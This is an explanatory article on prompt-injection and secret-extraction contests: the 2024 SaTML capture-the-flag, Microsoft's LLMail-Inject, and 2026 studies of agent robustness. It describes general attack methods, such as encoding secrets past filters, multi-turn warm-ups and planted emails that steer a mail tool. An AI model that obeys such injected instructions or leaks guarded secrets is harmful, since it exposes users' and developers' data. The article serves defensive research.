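The alignment review left out most research on people who write to a model to subvert it. Ghosh had worked on that problem a few months before the review appeared, as a competitor in a capture-the-flag contest that was part of the 2024 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML). In such a contest, one side guards a secret string, the flag, and the other tries to obtain it. The organizers wanted to find out whether prompts and filters simple enough for any developer to use could stop a chatbot from revealing a secret.

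### Ghosh's part

Ghosh is listed eighth of 21 authors on *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* by Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024), which appeared in the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track. A note on its first page lists her among fourteen authors who "submitted awarded defenses and attacks". The organizers of the IEEE SaTML contest had offered to invite some of the winners to co-author a paper on the results. The contest website lists thirteen organizers, and Ghosh is not among them.

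Four teams shared the six prizes. Neither the paper nor the organizers' announcement of the winners lists the teams' members, so neither identifies Ghosh's team. The note also doesn't show whether she worked on a defense, an attack or both.

### How the contest worked

Each defending team had to protect a random string of six letters and digits, which the contest software put in the system prompt of GPT-3.5 or Llama-2-70B. Teams had to write a defense prompt that told the model how to guard the string. Teams could also add a Python filter, which inspected and changed the model's replies, and an LLM filter, which had a language model edit them. Each of these three parts could be at most 512 characters long.

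The organizers tested each defense on questions from two standard benchmarks and in trial conversations, and they disqualified any that badly impaired ordinary answers. Without this rule, a defense could have protected the secret by making the chatbot refuse every request. They also barred defenses that put the secret entirely out of the model's reach. In a real product that would often be the best protection, since a developer can leave a password out of the prompt. But the contest tested the harder case, where the model needs access to the private information, as an assistant does when it answers questions about a mailbox.

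Teams could not change their defenses after the deadline in January. In the practice phase that followed, attackers could chat with every defense as much as they liked. In the scored phase, from February 4 to March 3, each defense had one fixed secret, and attackers lost points for every chat. A team had ten guesses at each secret. Each secret was one of 62⁶, or about 57 billion, possible strings of six letters and digits, so a team had almost no chance of finding it by guessing at random.

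A team that extracted a secret scored:

score = (1050 − 50 × chats used + bonus) × 0.85ⁿ

Here n is the number of teams that have extracted the secret so far. The bonus was 200 points for the first team, 100 for the second and 50 for the third, with more gradual bonuses in the opening days. Suppose team A is the first to break a defense, in three chats, and team B later breaks it in five. Team A's score for that defense is 935 until team B succeeds, then falls to (1050 − 150 + 200) × 0.85², or about 795. Team B scores (1050 − 250 + 100) × 0.85², or about 650. Each further break lowered every team's score for that defense, so teams gained most from defenses that few others could break.

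### Every defense failed, but not equally

The contest had 163 registered teams. Thirty-nine of them submitted 72 defenses, and the organizers accepted 44. Attackers held 137,063 chats with the accepted defenses and obtained the secret in 5,461, or 4 percent. They broke every defense at least once.

The 4 percent figure makes the defenses look stronger than they were, because an attacker who fails can try again. Debenedetti and colleagues also count 1,186 pairings of an attacking team with a defense, which averaged 116 chats each. In 610 of these pairings (51 percent), the team got the secret at least once.

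*Thanks to everyone and congrats to the winners!* (2024) reports that team Hestia's two defenses took first and second place and were broken only three times in total. Five teams broke RSLLM's best defense, and six broke WreckTheLine's. WreckTheLine also won the attack track by breaking all 42 defenses other than its own. These included both of Hestia's, so WreckTheLine must have been the only team to break one of them. Without WreckTheLine, that defense would have remained unbroken. But a company with millions of users cannot count on the best attackers to stay away or to keep their methods to themselves.

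### Decoys and filters

All three winning defense teams put false secrets in the system prompt as decoys, in the same format as the real one. An attacker who got the model to reveal a secret might get a decoy and waste a guess on it. Hestia labeled one decoy the "first secret", expecting attackers to ask for the first one. Decoys failed because they were static. Attackers kept seeing the same strings, recognized them as false, and had the model disregard them.

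Filters removed the secret from the model's replies, along with variants such as the same letters with their case swapped or in a common encoding. Such a filter catches only the forms its designer anticipated, and a language model can express a six-character secret in many ways. The winning attackers got the model to give the secret in a form the filter did not catch.

RSLLM and Hestia also altered the capitalization of replies. A typical secret had five letters and one digit, so an attacker who knew the characters but not their case would have had 2⁵ = 32 possibilities to choose from and a 31 percent chance of finding the right one in ten guesses. Attackers got around this by having the model convey the case separately.

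The filters in a few defenses helped attackers by responding differently when a reply contained the true secret, which let attackers confirm a guess without using one of their ten guesses. The most successful attackers worked out how a defense operated from its behavior, then designed their attack around it.

Hestia's members noticed that six of the seven best defenses used Llama-2, although GPT-3.5 was better at following instructions. They suggested that GPT-3.5 was harder to trick into revealing the secret, but that an attacker who succeeded could get it to follow complicated instructions for disguising the secret. Llama-2 was easier to trick but usually produced only slight variations of the secret, which filters caught. This explanation is plausible, but nobody tested it by running the same defenses on both models.

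### Do longer conversations work better?

Earlier contests of this kind had mostly allowed one message per attempt. Debenedetti and colleagues let attackers hold conversations, and they conclude that longer ones are more successful. They give the distribution of lengths separately for successful and unsuccessful chats. Combining these with the totals gives an approximate success rate for each length:

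| Attacker's messages | Successful chats | All chats | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,700 | 112,300 | 3.3% |
| 2 | 630 | 12,900 | 4.9% |
| 3 | 310 | 3,500 | 9.0% |
| 4 to 7 | 690 | 6,100 | 11.3% |
| More than 7 | 130 | 2,400 | 5.5% |

The success rate more than triples between one message and four to seven, then falls by half. These figures do not prove that length causes success, because attackers decided when to stop. A team would tend to continue a chat if the model began to give way and abandon it if the model flatly refused, and that alone would make longer chats more successful. Skilled teams may also have preferred multi-message chats, while automated attempts may have inflated the number of single messages. The rate could fall after seven messages because attackers persisted against the hardest defenses.

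An experiment could settle the question by randomly assigning the same attack to be sent in one message or several. Two of the three winning attack teams reported that starting with harmless questions made the model more cooperative, which is some evidence for a real effect. Debenedetti and colleagues go further and call tests with a single message inadequate. Such tests miss some attacks, but two-thirds of the successful chats contained only one message, so a defense that fails these tests is vulnerable to the most common kind of attack in the contest.

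### How far the lessons carry

The best-supported lesson is that defenses that withstand simple attacks can fail against adaptive ones, which attackers design for a particular defense and revise in response to it. In the contest, such defenses often fell to teams that had guessed how they worked. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in 2025 researchers used adaptive attacks to break twelve defenses more than 90 percent of the time, although those defenses had stopped nearly all fixed attacks. NIST, the American standards agency, also concluded from its own experiments with AI agents that evaluations need to be adaptive.

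The lesson about filters is harder to generalize because the contest had only one task. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that defense will be harder elsewhere, since a developer who wants to block misinformation or protect other customers' data has no exact string to search for. They are probably right that such content is harder to recognize. But a six-character secret is also unusually easy to disguise, and an attacker who wanted a long contract would have to get far more text past the filter.

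Defenders also had fewer options than a company has. They could not retrain the model, examine its internal activity or change anything once the attacks began. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 were both 2023 models, so the contest's success rates are weak evidence about current models.

The dataset's labels miss some successes, for instance when a team extracted a secret piece by piece over several chats and only the last chat counted as a success. The organizers checked a sample and found such cases rare. Repetition is a larger concern for anyone training a model on the data. The 137,063 chats have only 40,878 different first messages, which begin with 6,402 different strings of 20 characters. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more attacks made agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same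 attack many times.

### A second contest, with planted emails

The SaTML attackers talked to the model directly. A year later, Microsoft ran a contest in indirect injection, in which a stranger's email subverts an AI office assistant. Ghosh is not among the organizers named in Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* and did not co-write *LLMail-Inject*, the report by Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025).

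Participants wrote emails meant to make a simulated assistant send a message that its user had not requested. An attack succeeded only if the assistant's search retrieved the email, the email got past the defenses, and the model called its mail tool with the right recipient and content. Participants knew how the defenses worked but could not see the model's replies. In two rounds between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people made 461,640 submissions.

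Fewer than 1 percent of the 370,724 submissions in the first round succeeded completely, largely because of the detectors. About 24,400 submissions got the model to send exactly the right message, but the detectors caught about 21,400 of these, or 88 percent. The detectors were also more likely to flag attacks that steered the model effectively. Among flagged submissions, 19 percent got the model to call the mail tool, compared with 4 percent of those the detectors missed.

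Abdelnabi and colleagues compare the defenses by the share of teams that eventually beat them, which allows for repeated attempts. These are the results with GPT-4o-mini for the most complex scenario, in which the email also had to extract a figure from another message:

| Defense | How it works | Teams that beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Looks for signs of an attack in the email's wording | 60% |
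| Spotlighting | Marks the emails as data and tells the model not to obey them | 53% |
| TaskTracker | Looks in the model's internal activity for a change of task | 44% |
| LLM judge | Asks a language model whether the email is an attack | 32% |
| All combined | Applies every defense at once | 17% |

The classifier did worst because real work emails are full of instructions, and many attacks read like ordinary requests from a colleague. The judge did much better but takes more computation, since it needs another language model to read the emails.

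For the second round, Microsoft strengthened the defenses using what it had learned from the first, which the rules of the SaTML contest had not allowed. Nobody beat the combined defenses on GPT-4o-mini in that round. This is the most encouraging result from either contest, but the round lasted only five weeks and used only the two simpler scenarios for retrieving mail. Microsoft also changed several defenses at once, so the result does not show which change mattered.

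Abdelnabi and colleagues later tried the collected attacks on models that had not been in the contest, without these detectors. The attacks succeeded 58 percent of the time on GPT-4o, 23 percent on GPT-5, and 32 percent on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. In older tests, fewer than 5 percent of attacks had succeeded on Meta SecAlign. Those tests used a small number of fixed templates, so a model could do well on them and still fail against people who wrote their own attacks.

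### Defenses in 2026

Leading models now resist most attacks that people write by hand. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Several AI companies, the UK AI Security Institute and a center within NIST took part in the project. Attackers broke every model, but their success rates ranged from 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro down to 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5. Most attacks also had to leave no trace in the agent's final answer, so the office worker would see a normal summary of her mail. The attackers knew more about the agent's task than a stranger usually would, which probably raised their success rates.

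Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that by the fall of 2026, attacks from that contest succeeded less than 1 percent of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then used a team of cooperating AI agents to attack seven models in 100 scenarios, with up to 320 attempts at each scenario. The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood every attempt in only 66 scenarios. The three models with downloadable weights, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each did so in one.

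The low rates in the public contest and the high ones at Google DeepMind are compatible, because one is a rate per attempt and the other a rate per scenario. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.005 and k = 320, this is 80 percent. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows how a tiny failure rate per attempt can become a large one over many automated attempts.

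The attacker's quality also mattered. Gemini 4 Argon held out for 150 attempts in all 100 scenarios when weaker Gemini models attacked it, but in 87 when the attacker was a copy of itself. Better models may therefore strengthen both attack and defense.

The experiment makes the danger look greater than it would be in a finished product, for two reasons. The researchers switched off the protections that Google runs outside its Gemini models and had the attackers aim for harmless actions, which a model has less reason to refuse. In a smaller trial with an older Gemini model and its outside protections switched on, the attackers succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios. That trial used a weaker attacker and only 25 attempts per scenario, so it does not measure how much the protections helped.

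Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on training the model alone. Developers can also put limits in the software around the model, so that a successful injection can do less damage. For example, the office assistant's software could refuse to send anything to an address that appears only in a stranger's email, even if the model proposes it. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) describes a system of this general type for groups of agents. No attack succeeded against it in one benchmark, and in another it completed 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks than agents with individual safeguards.

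Adaptive attackers have previously overturned results such as a score of zero on a benchmark. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that defenses outside the model lack standardized, independent adaptive tests. Its adaptive attack did no better than the ordinary one against the defense it examined, succeeding 2.6 percent of the time compared with 4.2 percent. The result is promising for limits outside the model, but the test was small and covered a single defense, and the paper leaves stronger attacks for later work.
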